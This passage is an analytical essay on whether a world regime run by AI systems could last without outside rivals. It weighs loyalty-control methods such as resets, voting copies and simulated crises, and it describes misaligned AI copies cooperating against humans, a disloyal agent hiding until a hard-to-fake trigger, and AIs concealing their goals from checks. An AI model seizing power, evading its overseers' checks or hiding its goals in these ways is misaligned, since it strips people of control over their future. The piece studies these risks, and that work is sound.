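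*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that such a regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders still believes in it. A regime with freer rivals can't isolate its future leaders, because they need to know what foreigners are doing for the country to keep up, and what they learn demoralises them. A world government could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind anyone. According to a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years, and then last a thousand years or more, at 5 per cent.

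The Soviet Union fits this argument well, but North Korea does not. It has survived since 1948 beside a South Korea that became far richer, and its third leader is reported to have gone to school in Switzerland. Caplan has since offered another explanation for why successors soften, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*. Revolutions bring ruthless believers to power, but an established regime attracts cautious careerists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. On this view, Gorbachev did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have kept him in office, and he was too squeamish for that. If careerism explains most of the softening, successors would also soften in a world state, and removing the visible alternative would help the regime less than the 2008 chapter implies.

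The law professor Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that emigration gives people a better choice than voting does, because one vote almost never decides an election but a person who moves gets a different government. Nobody could leave a bad world government. Somin also thinks that rival, freer societies have been the greatest threat to the survival of totalitarian regimes, either by overthrowing them or by setting an example. He concedes that a world state might make it easier to move between regions, and a discontented official could then find a milder governor without leaving the state.

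Emigration can also protect a regime, which Somin doesn't consider. In 1980 Cuba allowed about 125,000 people to leave by boat from the port of Mariel, including many of its most discontented citizens. Rebels against a government of the whole Earth would have no sanctuary abroad, but that government also couldn't let its discontented citizens emigrate.

### What loyal AI agents would change

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove the internal causes of collapse as well as the foreign ones. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They conclude that people could then build an institution that pursued a chosen goal for millions of years,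 and perhaps for trillions.

They list foreign intervention among the reasons that governments have failed in the past. Their examples include the defeat of Nazi Germany, the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, and Caplan's argument that Soviet officials lost faith when they saw how people lived in the West. They write that these effects "would not be relevant if the world was highly unified". They claim only that unifying the world would be feasible if enough of it agreed.

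Another threat is internal rebellion, which they divide into two kinds. In the first, the regime's essential supporters, such as the army, launch a coup or let one succeed. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, there would be no such supporters to turn against the regime. In the second, rebels win despite the supporters' opposition, which becomes implausible if the regime is far stronger than its population.

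Caplan considers the death of rulers the main source of change in communist states. AI systems don't age, and copies kept in many places would survive accidents and assassinations. But the gain in stability may be modest. An analysis by Anders Sandberg indicated that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged, so most dictators must lose power for other reasons.

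Their strongest claims concern what they call a dominant institution. They give it three properties:

- It has uncontested military and economic power.
- It can make any number of AI agents that stay loyal to its goals.
- It tries to survive and to keep its power for as long as possible.

An AI regime covering the whole Earth would not need human workers, so people could not hurt it by striking, only by actively harming it. Its loyal AI systems could far outnumber the people or disloyal AIs they had to watch. It would mainly have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power of similar strength, or leaving to settle space. Those who think such a regime could last answer Kant's doubt about its size by pointing out that China already administers close to a fifth of the world's population, and they see no fundamental barrier to extending this to everyone.

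Watching everyone would be expensive at first. In 2022, they note, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of the AI chips then in common use, which together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. At that price, one human-level AI watching each of eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world economy produces. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about $7 trillion, or about 6 per cent of today's world output. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and they think AGI would speed this up while making the world much richer. They also think an institution could manage with much less surveillance. Still, a regime that had just taken over might have to govern for some years without watching everyone.

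Most of the argument depends on loyalty, which the institution could maintain in several ways. It could store an exact copy of an AI system with its original goals, and restart that copy whenever a hard question came up. It could often reset its working agents to a state it had already tested. Several copies that had seen slightly different information could vote on a decision, and less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones. The institution could also run agents through simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Machiavelli's sultan moved his ministers around so that none of them gathered a following, whereas an AI regime could erase everything a governor had learned since its appointment.

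None of this is certain to work, and the three are less confident about loyalty than about the rest of their case. They think it more likely than not that an institution could almost entirely eliminate the internal sources of drift in its goals. But testers can't simulate every situation, so a disloyal agent could behave well until it saw a signal that is easy to recognise but very hard for a tester to produce, such as the prime factors of a particular huge number. The three are also unsure about computer security, because a single hack might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world but not in a divided one.

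In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument. He thinks institutions covering the whole world could last longer simply because they lack outside competition, which has been an important source of pressure to change. He also suggests a future dictatorship might not need to watch its people, because most of them would probably be AIs it had designed to support it. But an AI regime would start with billions of people it had not designed, and this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

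The same transition could also happen with humans in charge. In a work-in-progress note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it, if AI systems improved themselves fast enough to leave every other country far behind. Until then, other states could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make advanced chips, unless the leading country gave them access to its AI. They also warn that excluded countries might steal the AI system or attack the project. On this account, outside rivals would have most of their influence before the new power covered the Earth, and would lose it quickly afterwards.

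### The Aztec example

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat foreign intervention and internal rebellion separately, but their Aztec example involves both. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. His first important allies were the Totonacs on the coast, who paid tribute to the Aztecs, and he persuaded them to seize the emperor Moctezuma's tribute collectors. He was also joined by Ixtlilxochitl, a prince who had lost a dispute over the throne of Texcoco, one of the three cities that ruled the empire together. Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered, joined him as well. When Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had already killed a large part of the city's defenders.

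The Spaniards were invaders, but to the Totonacs and Ixtlilxochitl they were also sponsors. They brought steel weapons, horses and a reason to think that the Aztecs could lose. Without them, the Totonacs would still have resented the tribute, and Ixtlilxochitl would still have wanted his throne. Either might have rebelled later, but we can't know whether they would have succeeded. A world government would face no outsiders like the Spaniards, and it would already have conquered independent peoples like the Tlaxcalans, but it would still have discontented subjects like the Totonacs and Ixtlilxochitl.

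Foreign sponsors of revolt depend on disaffected insiders, as Machiavelli saw. If a regime's officials and soldiers can't turn against it, a sponsor loses its most useful recruits.

### Loyalty and rivals together

Whether having no outside rivals protects an AI regime depends on how loyal its AI agents are, meaning how reliably they pursue the regime's goals.

| | Outside rival | No outside rival |
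|---|---|---|
| **Agents reliably loyal** | A sponsor can reach only the human population. The main danger is losing a war. | Revolt has almost no chance. |
| **Agents not reliably loyal** | Agents can revolt with or without a sponsor. | Agents can still revolt, as Qin's officers and officials did. |

If the regime's AI agents are loyal, a foreign sponsor has no one inside the regime to work with. It could still smuggle weapons to human rebels, as the CIA did in Afghanistan. But the Afghans were fighting a Soviet army whose soldiers could grow tired and whose government had to answer for their deaths. A regime defended by loyal machines would have neither weakness, so human rebels would probably need help on the scale of an invasion, and sponsoring them would have little advantage over invading directly.

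If loyalty has broken down, the rebels don't need a sponsor, because the agents who change sides already control weapons, factories and communications. Li Congke took the Chinese throne in 934 without foreign help, because the army sent against him joined him.

Having no outside rival to sponsor a revolt protects a regime most when a moderate share of its agents turn against it. Suppose that an unaided revolt wins if a third of the agents join it, and a revolt with a strong sponsor wins if a tenth do. With or without a sponsor, the regime survives if 2 per cent of its agents turn and falls if half do. A sponsor decides the outcome only when the share is between a tenth and a third. These thresholds are invented, but there would be a similar range for any thresholds as long as a sponsor reduces the share a revolt needs.

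Human officials often fall into that range because each has different grievances and fears, so some turn while others wait, but copies of one AI system may not. In a footnote, MacAskill and Hadshar estimate how far a multinational AI project would reduce the risk of autocracy. If each country's leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting autocracy, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 per cent. That calculation treats the leaders as independent. Copies of one AI system would tend to share any hidden flaw, so if there were a 20 per cent chance that one copy had it, the chance that all four did would be close to 20 per cent. In a regime made up of copies, then, either very few agents would turn or nearly all would, and a sponsor would rarely tip the balance. Differences in what the copies had learned could still split them, but frequent resets would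 limit those differences.

Even a regime that ruled the whole Earth would be more exposed to sponsored revolt if it were made up of several different AI systems. Each might control its own data centres, factories and weapons, and if two of them quarrelled, one could help rebels against the other, as Machiavelli's barons could.

Rivals can also affect loyalty, so the rows and columns of the table aren't fully independent. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition has pushed societies into changes that nobody chose, such as the rise of agriculture, and that a world government could in principle stop this. For an AI regime, the most dangerous change would be replacing its own AI systems. With a rival of similar strength, it would have to keep building more capable systems or fall behind, and each new one might have different goals. Without a rival, it could keep using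 old systems that it understood well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods to check its AIs because it could stop anyone else from using better ones, and that it could even halt technological progress.

Caplan's dilemma has the same form, with new AI systems in place of future leaders. I think this is the best argument that a regime without rivals would be safer from revolt, and it has little to do with anyone arming rebels.

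### Whether a misaligned AI could trust its own copies

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they do not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. The institution they describe belongs to people who have learned to give AI systems the goals they want, whereas an AI regime in the sense used here exists because people failed to do that. The AI in charge would have to solve a version of the same problem, since it would need copies or successors to govern the planet.

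An AI could most easily trust exact copies of itself, because they would start with the same goals. But copies with the same goals wouldn't always cooperate. Copies of a human brain, for example, could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. The same could happen with an AI trained in a way that left it wanting something for itself, such as a high score or its own survival. A thousand copies that each wanted to survive would have a reason to help one another against humans, but less reason once humans were no longer a threat. If the AI instead wanted the world to be a certain way, every copy would want the same world.

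More capable successors would be harder to keep loyal. The AI might not understand how its own goals arose any better than its makers did, and it could not be sure of passing them on. It might refuse to build any successor, which would be reasonable if it had no rivals. It would have some advantages over its makers. It could compare a changed copy with a stored original, and it could use all the planet's computers without a competitor hurrying it.

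The early years look the most dangerous for the regime. It would be running a world economy it had not designed, perhaps still with human workers, before it had tested its copies in most of the situations they would face. Rebels would still have weapons and people who knew how to use them. A foreign sponsor could do the most damage in that period, but a regime that had beaten every other government would face no foreign sponsors. Qin was in a similar position after conquering its last rival state in 221 BCE, and it still collapsed.

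### An illustrative calculation

A regime can end in several ways, and their yearly probabilities add up to roughly the total hazard rate. If that rate stays constant at *h*, the regime lasts 1/*h* years on average and has a (1 − *h*)ᵗ chance of surviving *t* years.

Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, that gives it about a 63 per cent chance of becoming one. Somin writes 37 per cent, but that is the chance that it stays a democracy, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. The correct figure makes his case stronger.

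Suppose that a world regime with foreign rivals would have a 1 per cent chance of breaking up each year, and that 0.3 points of this came from sponsored revolt. All the figures are illustrative. The 0.3 loosely follows the estimate that sponsors made possible about a third of rebel victories since 1945, but regimes also end in other ways, so it may be too high. Removing the rivals would remove the 0.3 points, but it might also weaken the unity that comes from fear of an enemy. The last row adds 0.2 points for this.

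| | Yearly hazard | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rivals | 1.0% | 100 years | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| Without rivals | 0.7% | 143 years | 50% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Without rivals, less unity | 0.9% | 111 years | 40% | 1 in 8,400 |

Removing the sponsors adds 43 years to the regime's average life, but the loss of unity subtracts 32. If the loss of unity raised the yearly risk of breakup by more than 0.3 percentage points, the regime would be worse off without rivals.

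The weakest part of the example is its assumption of a constant hazard. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Such a regime can start out fragile if it becomes safer quickly enough.

The regime's chance of lasting depends heavily on how quickly its yearly risk of falling declines. If it had a 5 per cent chance of falling in each of a series of periods, starting with one of ten years and doubling in length each time, its yearly risk would halve from one period to the next, but its total risk would keep growing. It would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 42 per cent chance of surviving seventeen, or about 1.3 million years. If the risk per period also halved each time, from 5 per cent to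 2.5 and so on, the chance of never falling would be about 90 per cent.

Suppose a regime's risk of falling is the same every year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. In the example, removing sponsored revolt lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 143, which is still about ten thousand times too high. Almost all of the remaining reduction would have to come from agents that stayed loyal.

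## Could a new outside sponsor appear after such a regime took power?

An AI regime that had defeated every other government would at first face no foreign power on Earth, but that could change. A state or a rival AI system might survive the conquest, part of the regime might break away, settlers might leave the planet, or an alien civilisation might arrive.

### A rival that survives the conquest

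An AI system might seize most of the world but not a country that could still fire nuclear weapons. That country could then sponsor rebels elsewhere from the first day. A rival AI system could also survive in hiding. Most of the leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A trained model is a file, so the regime's opponents could keep a copy on a disk and start it up years later. But to help a revolt much, it would need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are far harder to hide than a disk.

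How much a survivor could do would depend on how far it lagged behind the regime. In late November 2026 the best public model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. It scored 65 points on a combined set of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that slightly older Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to grow to about nine months, because the US government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

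So a surviving AI rival would more likely be another American company's system than another country's. The United States also has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, by 80,000 Hours' count. China stays close partly because its companies train on the answers of American models, reuse methods that others have already proved and pick up ideas that leak out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without this China would be 13 to 14 months behind. An AI regime would try to stop others from following it in these ways, so that estimate is a better guide than the current gap to how far behind a surviving state would be.

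Others think the gap is much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries work by Bloomberg Businessweek, describes a test in which seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the Chinese model, cost $11.91 for the task, compared with $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5. But a task that most models can complete doesn't show which is best at harder ones. A surviving state could arm rebels with cheap, adequate AI, but it would need AI close to the best to avoid being conquered itself.

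A lead of some months might close or grow. Tom Davidson examines which is likelier in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He supposes that AI and robots can do all work, so that a country can turn its output into more workers. A bigger economy would then grow faster as well as being bigger. In his simplest version, output at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

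where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is the same for every country. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of the world's output and everyone else has 40 per cent. By the time the leader's economy has grown tenfold, the others' has grown only two and a half times, and a lead of 1.5 to 1 has become 6 to 1. The formula cannot hold for ever, since it gives infinite output at a finite date, but the lead becomes very large well before then.

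Davidson then considers what could stop a leading country from outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it refused to trade, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to begin with. Together, the United States and its allies already have that much, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI might get the United States there alone. He thinks a stronger objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, and AI systems would, for example, teach German workers to build new robots in German factories, so the robots would be in Germany. He concludes, tentatively, that the leader probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its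 technology from spreading.

That effort would be easier for an AI regime than for a democracy, because the regime would have no competing companies to restrain and no voters to persuade. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, since no human would know the secrets. That is plausible, provided none of the AI systems leaked them.

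Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated the same contest for RAND, with one leader and one follower. The model tracked the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they used AI, and hardware, and was run 4,000 times with different parameter values. In about a fifth of the runs, conditions favoured the follower catching up. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment could adjust, the leader was at least 100 times richer within twenty years.

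Those shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for one number in the model. That number sets whether a lead in AI quality shrinks or grows, and he drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. About five runs in eight therefore had a self-reinforcing lead by assumption, and 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps occurred in those runs. Only about one in twenty of the other runs produced such a gap. Sytsma also assumes that the AI stays under its makers' control, so his model describes the race before a takeover better than the world after one.

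His results on timing are more useful here. He let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and other supplies once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in about 12 per cent of cases where the lead was self-reinforcing, and in about 93 per cent of other cases. A surviving state would probably have little time to act if AI systems were already improving themselves.

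Nuclear weapons might protect a state that had fallen far behind, allowing it to keep sheltering rebels. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters human governments because they don't want to lose their cities. An AI regime with copies of itself on every continent might accept that loss, so the protection would depend on what the regime valued and whether its factories and power stations could survive the attack.

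### A first split

If part of the regime broke away and held out, it could become an outside sponsor of revolts in the rest. A breakaway province might be more dangerous than a surviving state, because it would start with the same AI systems, weapons and factories as the regime it had left.

When Alexander the Great died in 323 BCE, no nearby state could match his empire. His generals fought over it, and within about fifty years the Ptolemies held Egypt, the Seleucids held most of the lands from Syria to Iran, and the Antigonids held Macedon. Smaller kingdoms then broke off from the larger ones. Pergamon, in the west of present-day Turkey, began as a fortress whose rulers stopped obeying the Seleucids in the 260s BCE. Cappadocia, further east, had its own king soon afterwards.

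About a century later these kingdoms chose a Seleucid king. Demetrius I, who had taken the Seleucid throne in 162 BCE, helped a rival drive out the king of Cappadocia and tried to get Cyprus by bribing its Egyptian governor. Attalus II of Pergamon responded by backing a pretender, a young man from Smyrna named Balas who looked like the former Seleucid king Antiochus IV. Attalus presented him as that king's son, Alexander, though most ancient writers call him an impostor. A former Seleucid treasurer took Balas to Rome, where the Senate gave him permission to claim the throne.

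Alexander Balas landed at Ptolemais, on the coast of present-day Israel, in 152 BCE, and the garrison let him in. He and Demetrius both tried to win over Jonathan, the leader of a Jewish revolt against Seleucid rule. Balas made Jonathan high priest and got his support. With help from Egypt, Pergamon and Cappadocia, Balas defeated and killed Demetrius in 150 BCE, and Ptolemy VI of Egypt gave him his daughter in marriage.

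Ptolemy's support for Balas did not last. In 147 BCE a son of Demetrius landed with Cretan mercenaries. Ptolemy marched into Syria as Balas's ally, put his own garrisons in the coastal cities, then changed sides and married his daughter to the new claimant. In 145 BCE the two of them beat Balas near Antioch. Balas fled to an Arab chief, who killed him. Ptolemy died of his own wounds within days. While the Seleucids fought one another, the Parthians took Media and then Babylonia, and Judaea stopped paying tribute.

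All three kings who sponsored Balas ruled lands that had belonged to Alexander or his generals, and two of their kingdoms had once been subject to the Seleucids. Rome, the only real outsider, gave permission but sent no army. Kingdoms formed from the old empire were enough to supply a pretender with money, troops and a royal marriage.

An AI regime with no outside rivals would therefore depend on preventing the first split. The first breakaway would have to succeed without a sponsor, but if it lasted, it could sponsor later ones. In the earlier example, a sponsor cut the share of agents that a revolt needed from a third to a tenth, so a revolt joined by a fifth of them would fail before any split but could win after a lasting one.

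A first split need not last, however. Most of Qin's empire was one state again within four years. A breakaway province could sponsor other revolts only if it survived long enough to have resources to spare, and a regime with fast communications and a large army might retake it within days. Under Davidson's formula, a province with 5 per cent of the economy would also fall further behind each year, even with identical technology, though one with 45 per cent could fight on nearly equal terms.

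Several AI systems ruling together might also be tempted to split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first split. AI systems that had conquered humanity together would face the same risk of repeated splits.

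Davidson suggests that a shared ideology, a single government or commitments enforced by AI could stop the process. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how two countries might make such a commitment. Each would build the treaty into all its police and military AIs and be able to check that the other had done so. Two AI systems could do the same if each could reliably read the other's goals from the numbers inside it. Nobody can yet do that for a large model, and a cheating system would try to hide its goals.

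### Settlers beyond Earth

A radio signal from Earth takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, and about 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun. A question and its answer take twice as long.

Distance matters because most ways of keeping agents loyal need someone nearby. A regime on Earth could reset its agents there often, watch them at work and stop any that misbehaved. It could still check agents on Mars several times a day, but they would have to handle emergencies alone. Messages to Mars would take much less time than a letter from London to Calcutta, which took months around 1800. Britain kept India despite that delay, though its governors there sometimes began wars that London had not approved.

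Controlling a colony around another star would be harder. News of a revolt at Proxima Centauri would take about four years to reach the regime. A fleet sent in response at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years, so the rebels would have nearly half a century to prepare. No such fleet exists, and the probe Voyager 1 would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance at its present speed. MacAskill thinks that advanced AI could soon make much faster craft possible, each carrying an AI and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival. Even at close to the speed of light, the regime's response would arrive more than eight years after the revolt began.

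A colony within the solar system could become dangerous sooner. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A small group that escaped and built enough solar collectors might outgrow the whole planet, and it would be close enough to help rebels there.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a dominant institution with loyal agents and no military equal. They argue that it could stop anyone from leaving Earth without permission. This looks feasible, since large rockets need launch sites and satellites can already detect the heat of a launch. The institution also wouldn't have to leave Earth itself for a very long time, because complex life there should last another one to two billion years, and AI systems might be able to stay longer. They add that the danger of a new outside sponsor would probably end once the institution had settled all the space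 within reach.

They also reply that the institution could send settlers whose values do not drift. Each expedition could carry exact copies of the original goals, protected against copying errors, and an agreed procedure for settling differences between colonies that meet. The institution could also keep its colonies in contact by settling only a few stars, a few light years apart. These measures depend on agents staying loyal, as rule on Earth does, but under harder conditions. If the copies shared a hidden flaw, the colony might contain no unaffected agent to correct it.

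Uncoordinated settlement would be riskier. Assadi describes a future in which settlers compete for space, and those who put all their resources into claiming more gradually displace those who want anything else. A regime that let many independent groups leave would then face rivals that nobody designed and that spread because they were good at expanding.

MacAskill also raises the possibility that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. In that case, whoever settled a system first could hold it indefinitely. A colony that broke away would be safe, but it would struggle to help rebels elsewhere, because landing troops or weapons in another system would mean attacking it. Most of its help would have to be sent by radio. It could recognise a rebel government, transmit weapon designs or a copy of a friendly AI system, and offer the example of a freer society. It could shelter few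 refugees, since they would first have to escape and then travel for years to reach it.

The same conditions that would make a distant colony permanent would also make it a weak sponsor. A breakaway colony on Mars would be a stronger sponsor, but the regime could reach it much more easily. Its example might harm the regime more than its weapons, as the West's example did in the Soviet Union, but only if the regime's agents could find it attractive.

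### Alien civilisations

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat aliens as the main exception to their argument, because an alien civilisation might be at least as strong as the regime when the two first met. They think the first sighting of one is probably billions of years away.

That estimate comes from Cook (2022), *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues developed the original model and announced it in *An Adventure*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A "grabby" civilisation expands quickly, visibly changes the space it controls and prevents new civilisations from arising there. Humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. Hanson and his colleagues explain this by supposing that grabby civilisations will fill much of space, which would prevent later civilisations from arising there.

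Cook widened the assumptions and updated them on three facts: we live in an advanced civilisation, it arose about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of some 5.5 billion, and we see no grabby aliens. The answer depends on how one reasons from one's own existence. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more observers like us, and under it Cook is almost certain that there will be many grabby civilisations in the region that light from here could ever reach. The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random pick from the observers in whatever world we are in, and under it Cook is about 85 per cent confident that there will be none in that region.

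Neither answer puts aliens close in time. In one of Cook's example worlds, with thousands of grabby civilisations, people on Earth would first see one after a median of about 1.5 billion years. In another, with far fewer, the median is about 20 billion. In the crowded world, the chance that their light reaches Earth in the next century is one in twenty million. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 2 billion a year. A regime with an even chance of lasting a million years would face a yearly risk of ending of 1 in 1.4 million, which is far higher, so aliens would hardly affect its chance of lasting that long.

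The numbers behind this are guesses about how hard each step in the evolution of intelligent life was and how many planets can support it. Cook's 85 per cent would reverse if planets around stars that outlive the Sun could support advanced life. The model also assumes that aliens change space in ways we could see. If they hid, not seeing them would be much weaker evidence of how near they are. Aliens who did arrive might not sponsor a revolt. The Spaniards needed local allies in Mexico because they were few and far from home, but a civilisation that had spread across galaxies might not need human rebels.

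### Which would come first

| Possible sponsor | Soonest it could matter | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving state or AI system | From the regime's first day | Current data on AI leads; uncertain models of how leads grow |
| Breakaway part of the regime | Any time, most likely in the early years | Many human empires; no evidence from AI |
| Colony in the solar system | Perhaps decades | Well-understood physics; no independent colony has ever existed |
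| Colony around another star | Decades to centuries at least | Known signal delays; speculation about ships and defence |
| Aliens | Probably billions of years | One family of models built on guessed inputs |

A surviving rival could become a sponsor soonest, but a first split within the regime has better historical support and is harder to rule out. The regime could use force to finish conquering its rivals or to ban launches. To prevent a split, it would need agents it could trust to use force, and those agents would be the most able to break away.
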